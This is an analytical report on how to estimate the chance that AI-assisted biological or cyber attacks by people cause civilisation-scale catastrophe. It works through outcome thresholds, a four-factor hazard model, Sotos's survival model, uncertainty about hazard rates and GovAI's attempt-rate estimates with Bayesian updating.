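# Estimating the probability that AI-enabled attacks cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe

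## Defining the outcome and the quantities to estimate

An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate attack that people plan, prepare or carry out using artificial intelligence. The two kinds that matter most for the worst outcomes are biological attacks, which spread disease, and cyberattacks on the software behind power, payments, hospitals and food supply. No attack, with or without AI, has yet brought down civilisation, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Other evidence is also thin, as Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, and experts often offer their best guess instead. Separate guesses about parts of the question are easier to check against evidence than a single guess about the whole, and they can be corrected one at a time.

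Very few people want to kill on a mass scale, and expertise alone does not seem to create that desire. The United States trains nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. This record is reassuring about people who spent years earning their skills, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which AI gives comparable skills to a much larger and less selected group. An attack that killed five people also reveals little about how well governments would contain one that threatened millions.

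*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) sorts expert fears into two broad paths: people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. This report covers only the first path. It includes any attack that someone sets an AI system to work on, however much of the work the system does alone, and excludes cases where an AI system acts against everyone's wishes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

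*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the general worry. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

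The main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard and expensive to make. Almost everybody would leave the easier method alone, but cities would still be destroyed, because in a population of billions a few people would use it out of hatred, for extortion, or because of delusion or curiosity.

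Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some actors would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion.

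The one-in-a-million figure is a judgement of plausibility and isn't based on a count. It may also be unstable. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković objects to treating the residual, the people willing to attack, as a fixed set, and argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies help to create its members. If he is right, political changes can raise or lower the number of people willing to attack even if the technology stays the same.

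The more harm one attack can do, the less easy attacks need to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make a weapon. If they produce one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive, though a technology that made this level of harm extremely easy could still be dangerous. If they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, one successful team is enough, and Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years.

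Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the harm that could come from relying too much on governance as the remedy. An estimator needs the probability of a catastrophe over a stated number of years, given the technology that people have or will soon have. Estimating this does not require settling the dispute, because the hypothesis concerns what happens "at some point" and gives no dates or rates.

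### Choosing the outcome

The probability depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe, a word people often use for very different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates cover accidents and loss of control as well as attacks, but they come from the same panel in the same survey, so most of the gap between them is due to the definitions.

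The thresholds in use vary widely. A threshold of 10,000 deaths would include a disaster on the scale of a severe earthquake. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey about the large language models behind today's chatbots, covered human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Its top severity level, as MIT FutureTech describes it, ranges from 1 million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence. A 10% probability of an outcome in that range could come almost entirely from outcomes near the lower end.

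Including financial losses makes outcomes even harder to compare. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 expected deaths with roughly $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to about $8 trillion, so a threshold of "1 million deaths or $100 billion" sets the financial criterion about eighty times lower than the criterion for deaths. A cyberattack could meet this threshold through financial losses without killing anyone.

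*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, discusses a higher threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. It notes that the 1918 influenza pandemic and several wars and famines already meet this threshold, and that cancer kills about 10 million people every year without ending civilisation. The highest threshold is extinction, which is how US law defines existential risk. Even extinction needs a precise definition, since some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left.

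| Threshold | Deaths as a share of humanity | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | about 0.0001% | for scale only |
| 100,000 deaths | about 0.001% | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* |
| 1 million deaths, or $100 billion | about 0.01% | MIT |
| 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion | about 0.1% | definition discussed by Willis and colleagues |
| 10% of humanity | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
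| 15% of humanity, or world output more than halved for over a decade | 15% | Bostrom |
| Extinction | all, or nearly all | US law, as reported by Willis and colleagues |

From here on, the working definition of a civilisation-scale outcome is the death of at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, or the lasting breakdown of the institutions that large societies depend on. Either can happen without the other. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, but medieval Europe's societies survived it. A cyberattack might wreck institutions while directly killing far fewer people. Willis and colleagues describe civilisation collapse similarly, as a fairly rapid social and political disintegration that usually brings mass death and economic decline.

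The institutional half of the definition is weaker because careful people could disagree about whether a breakdown was "lasting", whereas deaths can be counted, at least roughly. Bostrom's economic test is easier to apply, but world output could stay above half its former level even if many countries lost functioning governments.

A high threshold also excludes terrible events. In February 2025 NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise for senior leaders about a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had engineered with the help of AI. The pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and killed 60 million people, which is under 1% of humanity and less than a tenth of the threshold. Most of the expected deaths from attacks may come from smaller events like this, so an estimate of civilisation-scale risk understates the case for preventing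 attacks.

### Four factors

The quantity to estimate is the hazard rate, the expected number of civilisation-scale attacks per year at a given moment. It is the product of four factors.

hazard rate = N × r × s × q

- N is the number of capable actors, meaning people, groups or states that could carry out a large attack if they tried, where a large attack is one that gets past its first obstacles and begins to cause mass harm.
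- r is the attempt rate, the chance per year that one capable actor makes a serious attempt.
- s is the escalation probability, the chance that a serious attempt becomes a large attack.
- q is the response failure probability, the chance that a large attack crosses the civilisation-scale threshold despite all that defenders do to detect it, contain it and recover.

The first two factors, N and r, separate the many people who could attack from the few who would, a distinction that is also central to John Sotos's model of how long technical civilisations last. The choice of threshold mainly affects q. Much the same N, r and s apply whether the outcome is an epidemic of 100,000 deaths or the fall of civilisation, so published estimates with low thresholds are useful for those three factors but much less so for q.

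To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 capable actors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of making a serious attempt. That gives 0.1 attempts per year, or one per decade. If one attempt in ten becomes a large attack, there is one large attack per century on average. If one large attack in a hundred overwhelms the response, the hazard rate is 0.0001 per year, or one civilisation-scale attack per 10,000 years.

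### From a yearly rate to a probability over decades

An annual figure and a figure for "by 2050" can look wildly different and mean the same thing. To get from one to the other, add up the yearly rates over the period to find the expected number of events, n. The probability of at least one event is then

1 − exp(−n)

The formula comes from dividing the period into very short intervals. The chance of no event in each interval is one minus a tiny number, and multiplying these chances gives exp(−n), the chance of no event in the whole period. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−n). This assumes that the rates are known and that one event affects the chance of another only through those rates.

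Over 25 years, the invented numbers give an expected number of attempts, n, of 2.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92%. For large attacks, n is 0.25 and the probability is 22%. For civilisation-scale attacks, n is 0.0025 and the probability is 0.25%. The probability is almost equal to n when n is small, so simple addition is accurate enough, but it levels off towards 100% as n grows.

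The hazard from attacks can change quickly, because AI can change the number of capable actors within a few years. Natural hazards tend to be more stable. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, about one every 15,000 years, and there is little geological reason to expect a different rate in 2045. If the invented rate of 0.0001 a year for attacks doubled every five years, the expected number of catastrophes over 25 years would be 0.0155 and the probability of at least one about 1.5%, roughly six times the figure for a constant rate. Estimating the risk over the next few decades therefore requires some view of the trend as well as an estimate for this year.

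The flattening also explains Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an easily used technology of mass destruction by perhaps 5% or 10%, rather than the 50% one might expect. His reason is that nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with such a technology. It might be one person or many thousands, and he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere from one person up to a residual of 8,000, a span of 3.9 orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 0.3/3.9 of the risk, about 8%.

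In the four-factor formula, by contrast, halving r halves the hazard rate. The results differ because attacks are more common in Bostrom's scenario, where the technology is so easy that everyone who is willing can use it. Reducing the expected number of catastrophes from ten to five there lowers the probability of at least one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. When serious attempts are rare and most of them fail, halving the number of willing attackers nearly halves the risk.

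### Total risk and the part that AI adds

Biological and cyber attacks were possible before modern AI, so a forecast of total risk includes some risk that would exist without it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Those capabilities would therefore add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to store needs an estimate of the total risk, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how much risk that one model would add, given what people can already use.

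In GovAI's study of lone attackers, the modelled annual probability that one of them causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make complex pathogens and also helped with planning. This adds 12,000 expected deaths per year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. It also puts a rough upper limit on the added civilisation-scale risk. Even if all those expected deaths came from events that killed 800 million people, the annual probability of such an event would rise by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 67,000. This limit holds only if the model's death tolls include the very largest epidemics, which are the hardest to model.

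Added risk depends on the comparison world. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 1% and 5% are for slow and rapid AI progress, so the gap of four percentage points measures the effect of faster progress and excludes any risk that AI poses under slow progress. Some forecasters in that survey thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. If AI also helps defenders detect outbreaks or repair software fast enough, q falls while N rises, and the added risk could be negative.

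## Modelling many people who could attack and few who would

The idea of multiplying a large number of capable people by a small chance that each will attack comes partly from the search for alien life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any species that reaches space has computers good enough to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and that it destroys itself when some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

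Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put a similar thought into a model with two parameters. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does it. The chance that one of them does nothing in a given year is 1 − P. If they all decide independently, the chance that none of them acts in that year is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times, and the chance that civilisation survives to year y is

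(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the value of y that makes this probability one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 2 / (−E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, so the median is about 0.7/(E × P). The average survival time is longer, just under 1/(E × P), because a few civilisations last many times the median.

Sotos used authorship records in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, to estimate E at about 180,000 people. If P, each person's chance per year of ending civilisation, is one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.18 a year and the median survival time is about 4 years. If P is one in 100 million, the median is about 390 years. Nobody has measured P, and an error of a factor of 100 in it changes the median survival time by the same factor.

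Civilisation had a 24% chance of surviving the nearly eight years since the paper came out if the higher value of P is right, and a 99% chance if the lower value is. Our survival is therefore mild evidence against the 4-year figure. But it bears only on the product E × P, so it doesn't show whether far fewer than 180,000 people have the ability, or whether that many have it and almost none of them want to use it.

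### What the two parameters leave out

This model assumes that everyone who attempts an attack ends civilisation, so P combines three factors in the hazard rate: the attempt rate r, the escalation probability s and the response failure probability q. Suppose that one in a million is only a person's annual chance of making a serious attempt, and that, as in the invented figures from earlier, one attempt in ten becomes a large attack and one large attack in a hundred overwhelms the response. Each person's annual chance of ending civilisation is then one in a billion, and median survival rises from about 4 years to about 3,900. Both added probabilities are guesses, but leaving them out amounts to guessing that each equals 1, which is much less plausible.

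Publishing papers is also a poor test of who could carry out such an attack. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* lists money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill learned through practice rather than reading) among the limits on who can misuse biological information, so a discovery that would be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state may be useless to a terrorist. The limits also depend on the weapon, so a count of biologists can't be used to estimate the number of capable cyberattackers. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear bomb, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

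*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) challenges as a "myth" the related claim that the growth of amateur biology could supply bioterrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. It predates AI models that can advise a novice, so it is better evidence about the effect of cheap tools alone than about the present. The PubMed count can also be too low, because it misses people who work in secret state programmes and publish nothing, as well as anyone who has never written a paper but could succeed with AI help.

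The multiplication also assumes independence, as newer models usually do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events that happen at a given rate, to convert an average of 0.4 undetected nuclear breakout attempts per decade into a 33% chance of at least one in a decade. It acknowledges that real decisions to seek nuclear weapons are not truly independent. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, uses a version of this process from insurance, which assigns each event a loss of random size, and describes that model as simplistic.

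In an extreme case of clustering, attempts would come only in waves of four, perhaps because one attacker inspires imitators. An average of 0.4 attempts per decade would then mean 0.1 waves per decade, and the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% instead of 33%. But defenders would face four attacks at once. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, recall a scenario in which many people release viruses at about the same time and together cause a global catastrophe, though no single virus would have done so alone. So for a given average number of attempts, clustering makes an attack-free decade more likely but can make q much worse when attacks do come, and it could either raise or lower the hazard rate overall.

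### Growth in the number of capable actors

Shovelain and Turchin mainly criticise the two-parameter model for holding E and P constant. They call this assumption "unfounded" because technological civilisations tend to change quickly. With 100 groups (E) that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe (P), the cumulative risk takes a century to reach 10% and about 3,000 years to reach 95%. They find that if the number of groups doubles every two years, the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within about a decade.

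The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains queries about its own equations, and it miscalculates how quickly the risk rises. Its table shows the risk rising from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. The calculation multiplies the current number of groups by the number of years elapsed, as though every group had existed from the start. It also uses a growth rate that doubles the number of groups every 1.4 years instead of every two. If each year's groups are added separately and the number doubles every two years, the same rise takes between sixteen and seventeen years.

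The correction does not change the general lesson that, when the number of capable actors grows exponentially, an error in the starting rate mostly shifts the date of the danger. Shovelain and Turchin find that making each group ten times less dangerous delays the curve by only about five years, and with the corrected sum the delay is between six and seven. If the number of actors were constant, the same change would multiply the median survival time by ten.

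Exponential growth cannot go on for long. A group of 100,000 people that doubled every year would exceed the world's population in about 17 years. Shovelain and Turchin also point out that smaller catastrophes would probably come before larger ones and might halt the technological progress that creates new attackers. A curve that rises smoothly to 100% omits this possibility.

There are several reasons to expect the number of people who could attack to grow over the next few years, including cheaper equipment. Shovelain and Turchin note that because wealth is so unequal, halving the price of a tool in the United States roughly triples the number of people who can afford it, though being able to afford a tool is very different from being able to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that powerful dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, could become accessible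 to a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states. GovAI's model of lone attackers quantifies one form of this growth.

Growth in the number of capable actors can raise the risk substantially within five years. Suppose there are 100,000 capable actors, each with a one in 10 million chance per year of making a serious attempt. That makes 0.01 expected attempts a year and 0.05 over five years, for a 5% chance of at least one. If the number of capable actors instead doubles every year after the first, the expected attempts in the five years are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. These add up to 0.31, for a 27% chance of at least one. More than half of the total comes from the fifth year, so an estimator who assumes the number of capable actors will stay at its current level misses most of the risk.

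That calculation assumes that the newcomers attempt attacks at the same rate as the original 100,000, and there is no good reason to assume this. Years of training may filter out impulsive and disturbed people, in which case people who gain the same ability quickly would be more dangerous on average. Alternatively, people who already work with dangerous materials may have unusual opportunities and grievances, and the newcomers may be less inclined to attack. The five-year chance of an attempt is about 7% if the newcomers' rate is a tenth of the original one, and 93% if it is ten times the original. An estimate of N is therefore not much use unless it specifies who the additional people are.

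These are also only attempts. With the same invented figures for escalation and response, the 27% corresponds to a 0.03% chance of a civilisation-scale outcome in five years, before allowing for any change in defences.

### Known differences between actors

People differ in how likely they are to attack. Sotos says that letting this probability, P, vary around its mean always shortens survival, so a model that gives everyone the same P is, if anything, too optimistic.

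When actors are known to differ, treating them all as average underestimates the risk. If two people each have a 50% chance of ending civilisation this year, the chance that neither does is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If one has a 10% chance and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance of survival is the product of each person's chance of not ending civilisation, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal.

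With realistic values the effect almost vanishes. Take the 180,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, and move all of the danger to a single person, who now has an 18% chance per year while everybody else has none. Median survival falls from 3.9 years to 3.5. No spread of the same total could do more harm than that, and any believable spread does far less. An estimator can multiply N by the average attempt rate without knowing who the dangerous people are. (Police and intelligence services have every reason to want to know, since removing that one person would remove all the risk.)

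Differences in capability deserve more attention, because N counts everyone above a capability threshold, while real ability varies continuously. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete. They assume that power is very unevenly distributed, with a few strong actors and a great many weak ones. In their model, an attack probably comes from a strong actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

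Some invented numbers illustrate the reversal. Suppose 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of completing any given step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance. If an attack takes ten steps and everybody tries, about 3.5 strong actors and 0.06 weak ones succeed on average. If it takes five steps, about 6 strong actors and 24 weak ones succeed. Halving the number of steps multiplies the expected number of successes by less than two for strong actors and by about 400 for weak ones.

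AI could remove steps or make them easier, and a single N with a single s would not show that change. It is better to calculate N × r × s separately for a few broad classes of actor, such as states, organised groups and individuals, and then add the results.

### Uncertainty that every actor shares

Nobody knows the average rate across actors, which we have so far treated as known, and this uncertainty is harder to handle. Perhaps one capable person in a million makes a serious attempt each year, or perhaps one in a billion. If the safeguards on AI models are weaker than their developers believe, they are weaker against every attacker. Errors like these don't cancel out across a large population the way individual differences do.

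Sotos's rule reverses for this kind of uncertainty, so a wider spread of possible hazard rates around the same mean raises the chance of surviving any given period. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a paper on how artificial agents should value future rewards, gives the formula. The chance of surviving for a time t at a known hazard rate λ is exp(−λt), and the overall chance is the average of exp(−λt) over all possible rates, each weighted by its probability.

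Suppose the hazard rate is either 0.1% or 10% a year, with equal probability, and never changes. Over one year, the chance of survival is 99.9% at the low rate and 90.5% at the high rate. The average is 95.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 4.8%. Over 50 years, the chance of survival is 95.1% at the low rate and 0.7% at the high rate. The average is 48%, so the chance of catastrophe is 52%. Using the mean rate of 5.05% instead would give a 92% chance of catastrophe over the 50 years.

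The table compares the correct calculation with two shortcuts, one that treats the mean rate as certain and one that treats the geometric mean as certain. The geometric mean here is 1%, which is halfway between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Rate is 0.1% or 10%, equally likely | Mean rate of 5.05% | Geometric mean of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 32% | 40% | 9.5% |
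| 50 years | 52% | 92% | 39% |
| 200 years | 59% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The mean rate works well for a year and then becomes far too pessimistic, because it ignores what people learn from surviving. The same effect occurs in clinical trials. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) imagine a trial in which half of the 500 untreated patients have an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Those patients die at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at 0.1, so the group's initial death rate is 0.3. By time 5, only 21 of the high-risk patients are alive, compared with about 152 of the others. The group's death rate has fallen to about 0.15 and continues to fall towards 0.1, although no individual patient's risk has changed.

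Civilisation is a single case rather than a group of patients, and nobody knows which rate applies to it. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the 10% rate from one half to 27%, and the estimated hazard from 5% to 2.8% a year. After 50 such years the estimate would be below 0.2% a year. It would fall because people had better evidence that the lower rate had applied all along, not because the world had become safer.

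That inference is valid only if the rate stays constant, and with AI it probably won't. Quiet years with weaker models are poor evidence about the rate with stronger ones. If N keeps growing, the hazard may rise faster than continued survival lowers our estimate of it, and the 52% risk over 50 years would be too low.

For a given mean rate, the shape of the uncertainty can greatly change the long-run probability of catastrophe but barely affects the short-run one. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* reproduces a 1998 result by Sozou for the case in which the possible rates follow an exponential distribution, where low rates are the most likely and higher ones steadily less so. If the mean rate is k, the chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 5.05%, the chance of catastrophe is still 4.8% in one year, but 72% in 50 years instead of 52%. *Why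 wait?* (2026) derives a similar result for a whole family of distributions, showing that a wide spread of hazards makes the effective rate decline with time.

Shared uncertainty also undermines Sotos's conclusion about the Fermi paradox. In his model, only one civilisation in 10^24 lasts 80 times the median lifetime, because the number of survivors halves with each median lifetime that passes. Suppose instead half of all civilisations have an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and half have 10%. The median lifetime is then 34 years, and about one civilisation in 30 lasts 80 times as long. A galaxy with many civilisations would have plenty of survivors for astronomers to find, unless something else removed them.

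### Why the mean rate governs the short run

Over a short period, the chance of at least one event is almost equal to the expected number of events, so averaging the chances is much the same as averaging the rates. The mean rate therefore gives nearly the right probability for one year, whatever the distribution, provided that a catastrophe within the year is unlikely even at the highest plausible rate. At 10% a year, the result is already slightly off after two or three years.

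People who are unsure of a rate by a factor of 100 often take the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, which in the example understates the one-year risk by almost a factor of five. The 4.8% is the frequency of catastrophe we would see across many worlds, half with each rate. Among 2,000 such worlds, about 1 low-rate world and 95 high-rate worlds would suffer a catastrophe in the first year. That is 96 in total, whereas a 1% risk would imply about 20.

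Bates takes the opposite view in *Dissolving AI Risk*. The essay concerns loss of control over AI rather than attacks, but the statistical question is the same. Bates argues that most models of AI catastrophe require several steps to all go wrong, and so produce many worlds with very low risk and a few with high risk. The headline estimate of 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds across simulated worlds. The ordinary average of the same results is about 9.7%, six times as high.

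There is a decent case for using geometric averages to pool several forecasters' estimates of the same quantity. The case is much weaker for averaging the risks in different possible worlds, because a catastrophe in a high-risk world counts in full however many safe worlds were also possible. The ordinary mean is the right summary for the probability that something happens next year.

Bates's claim that the distribution matters at least as much as any single figure is better supported. The mean can depend almost entirely on how much probability the estimator gives to the worst case. If the probability of the 10% rate is lowered from one half to one in twenty, the mean hazard falls from 5% to 0.6% a year. We would then very probably live in a low-risk world, as Bates says, but about 84% of next year's risk would come from the one-in-twenty chance that the rate is 10%.

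## Estimating how often anyone would try

Willing attackers are few and they hide their plans, so the attempt rate r is harder to measure than the number of people with the right skills. GovAI's study of lone attackers has a chapter on r. GovAI expects further research to narrow the estimate of r less than the other estimates in its model.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as trying. Someone might tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet but refuse to press a button that started one, and someone who would press the button might never work towards starting a pandemic. GovAI counts only people who put at least a month of serious effort in a given year into making a virus to use as a weapon.

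### Building a rate from reference classes

The method is to count related past events, divide by the number of people who might have taken part and by the number of years, and then judge whether epidemic terrorism is rarer or more common than those events. All results below are in attempts per million people per year.

Plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are the closest match. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. GovAI therefore takes half of the 13 cases, or 6.5, and divides by the 21 million science graduates in its model and by 30 years, which gives about 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. This figure may be too high, because many of the 13 probably had no interest in starting an epidemic, or too low,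 because some plots never reach a database. GovAI assumes these errors roughly cancel.

A stricter count gives a lower rate. Rose Hadshar, whose data GovAI uses, looked at organisations that had sought such weapons and asked which would have chosen a pandemic agent if they could have made one. She found one strong case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. After adjusting for uncertainty about the cases and for education, the total is about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 0.002 per million.

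In its main text, GovAI also estimates the rate of plots to assassinate a US president at about 0.1 per million, which seems to be a mistake. Americans are known to have plotted 32 times since the Second World War, and the adult population averaged about 175 million over that period, so the rate is roughly one plot per 400 million people per year, as GovAI calculates in its appendix. The main text instead uses 32 plots per 400 million. The correct figure is about 0.0025 per million, forty times lower.

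GovAI takes another approach, estimating how many American adults hold views that could justify causing an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for industrial society to collapse. It then estimates how many of them would act, based on how often jihadists and far-right extremists turn to violence. The median result is 0.1 attempts per year in the whole country, or 0.0005 per million people. The mean is 0.46 per year, or about one attempt every two years, because a few simulated worlds have many attempts. The same simulation gives an average wait of 47 years for an attempt, because worlds with almost no attackers dominate that average. The mean rate is the better guide to how many attempts to expect next year.

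The highest figures come from a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Their typical answers were about 10 per million for biology PhDs and 0.1 per million for other science graduates. Two people answered one in a thousand, which would mean about 150 biology PhDs working on an epidemic weapon each year.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How GovAI reads it |
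|---|---|---|
| Individuals who pursued biological agents | 0.01 | about right |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 when corrected | about right |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 | at least ten times too high |
| US mass shootings | 0.08 | at least ten times too high |
| Extreme beliefs, and how often people act on them | 0.0005 (median) | too low |
| Survey, biology PhDs | 10 | too high |
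| Survey, other science graduates | 0.1 | too high |

### Why 0.3 for PhDs and 0.03 for graduates

GovAI settles on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for people with a PhD in laboratory biology. Each has a 90% range from one-tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. Both estimates are judgements rather than calculations, though 0.03 happens to be the midpoint of 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected assassination figure, the midpoint would be 0.005.

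PhDs get the higher rate partly because they are more aware that such an attack is possible. They are also more likely to succeed, and a person who expects a 20% chance of success after three months of work has more reason to start than one who expects a 1% chance after a year. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an anthrax researcher.

GovAI's appendix averages estimates based on past incidents and on beliefs, and gets one attempt per billion people per year. This is 0.001 per million, one-thirtieth of the main text's figure of 0.03 for graduates. Given the published evidence, a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 per million seems easier to defend than 0.03.

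The estimate might need to be higher because many attempts never become public. American police forces have no general duty to report the plots they stop. The United States has had eight public incidents involving the toxin ricin this century, about one every three years, but some specialists told GovAI that more than ten people a year intend to use it. That is about thirty times the public rate, and multiplying 0.001 by thirty gives 0.03 again. The match is a coincidence, and using ricin is far easier than starting an epidemic, but the calculation shows how much the estimate can depend on a guess about how many attempts stay secret.

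If GovAI's range for PhDs describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the right figure for next year is its mean, about 0.8 per million, rather than the central estimate of 0.3.

### What an attack-free record proves

Suppose that nobody with the ability has made a serious attempt in the past ten years. GovAI estimates that about 89,000 people could make a dangerous virus and get past the practical obstacles, so ten quiet years amount to roughly 900,000 capable-person-years. If everyone has the same rate r, the chance of seeing no attempts in T person-years is exp(−rT). The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

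exp(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T

With T at 900,000 capable-person-years, the upper bound is 3.3 attempts per million capable people per year, eleven times GovAI's figure for PhDs. At a rate of 0.3 per million, we should expect 0.27 attempts in the ten-year period and a 76% chance of none. At 0.03 per million, the chance of none is 97%. Ten years without an attempt would be unsurprising at either rate, so it is only weak evidence for the lower one. Reducing the bound to 0.3 per million would take 10 million capable-person-years, or 111 years with 90,000 capable people.

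Even the survey's rate of 10 per million for biology PhDs is hard to rule out this way. Only about 22,000 of the capable people are biology PhDs, so that rate predicts 2.2 attempts by them in ten years and an 11% chance of none. But failed attempts by less capable people are also evidence about motive. Among all of the roughly 150,000 biology PhDs, the same rate predicts 15 attempts, and it is almost impossible that none happened. It is easier to believe that 15 people spent a month on the project and gave up without anyone finding out.

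That possibility also weakens the bound. If only one attempt in thirty ever becomes known, 900,000 person-years with no known attempts count as only 30,000, and the bound rises to 100 per million.

A Bayesian estimate avoids treating the bound as if it were a best guess. It starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible rates, and updates it as years pass. The usual choice for rates is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which works as though the estimator had already seen a attempts in b person-years. Its mean is a/b. After k attempts in a further T person-years, the mean becomes

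(a + k) / (b + T)

Setting a to 1 and b to 3.33 million gives a prior mean of 0.3 per million. Another year without an attempt among 90,000 capable people adds 0.09 million to the denominator and lowers the estimate to 0.29 per million. Setting a to 1 and b to 1 million gives a prior mean of 1 per million and a 90% range of 0.05 to 3 per million, which is closer in width to GovAI's range for PhDs.

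| Further quiet years | Prior mean of 0.3 per million | Prior mean of 1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

A high, uncertain starting estimate falls faster as years pass without an attempt, and after 50 such years the two estimates are nearly equal. One attempt in the first year would raise the 0.30 estimate to 0.58, and it would take another 36 years without an attempt to return to 0.30. The update should cover only future years, because GovAI's figure already reflects the lack of past attempts.

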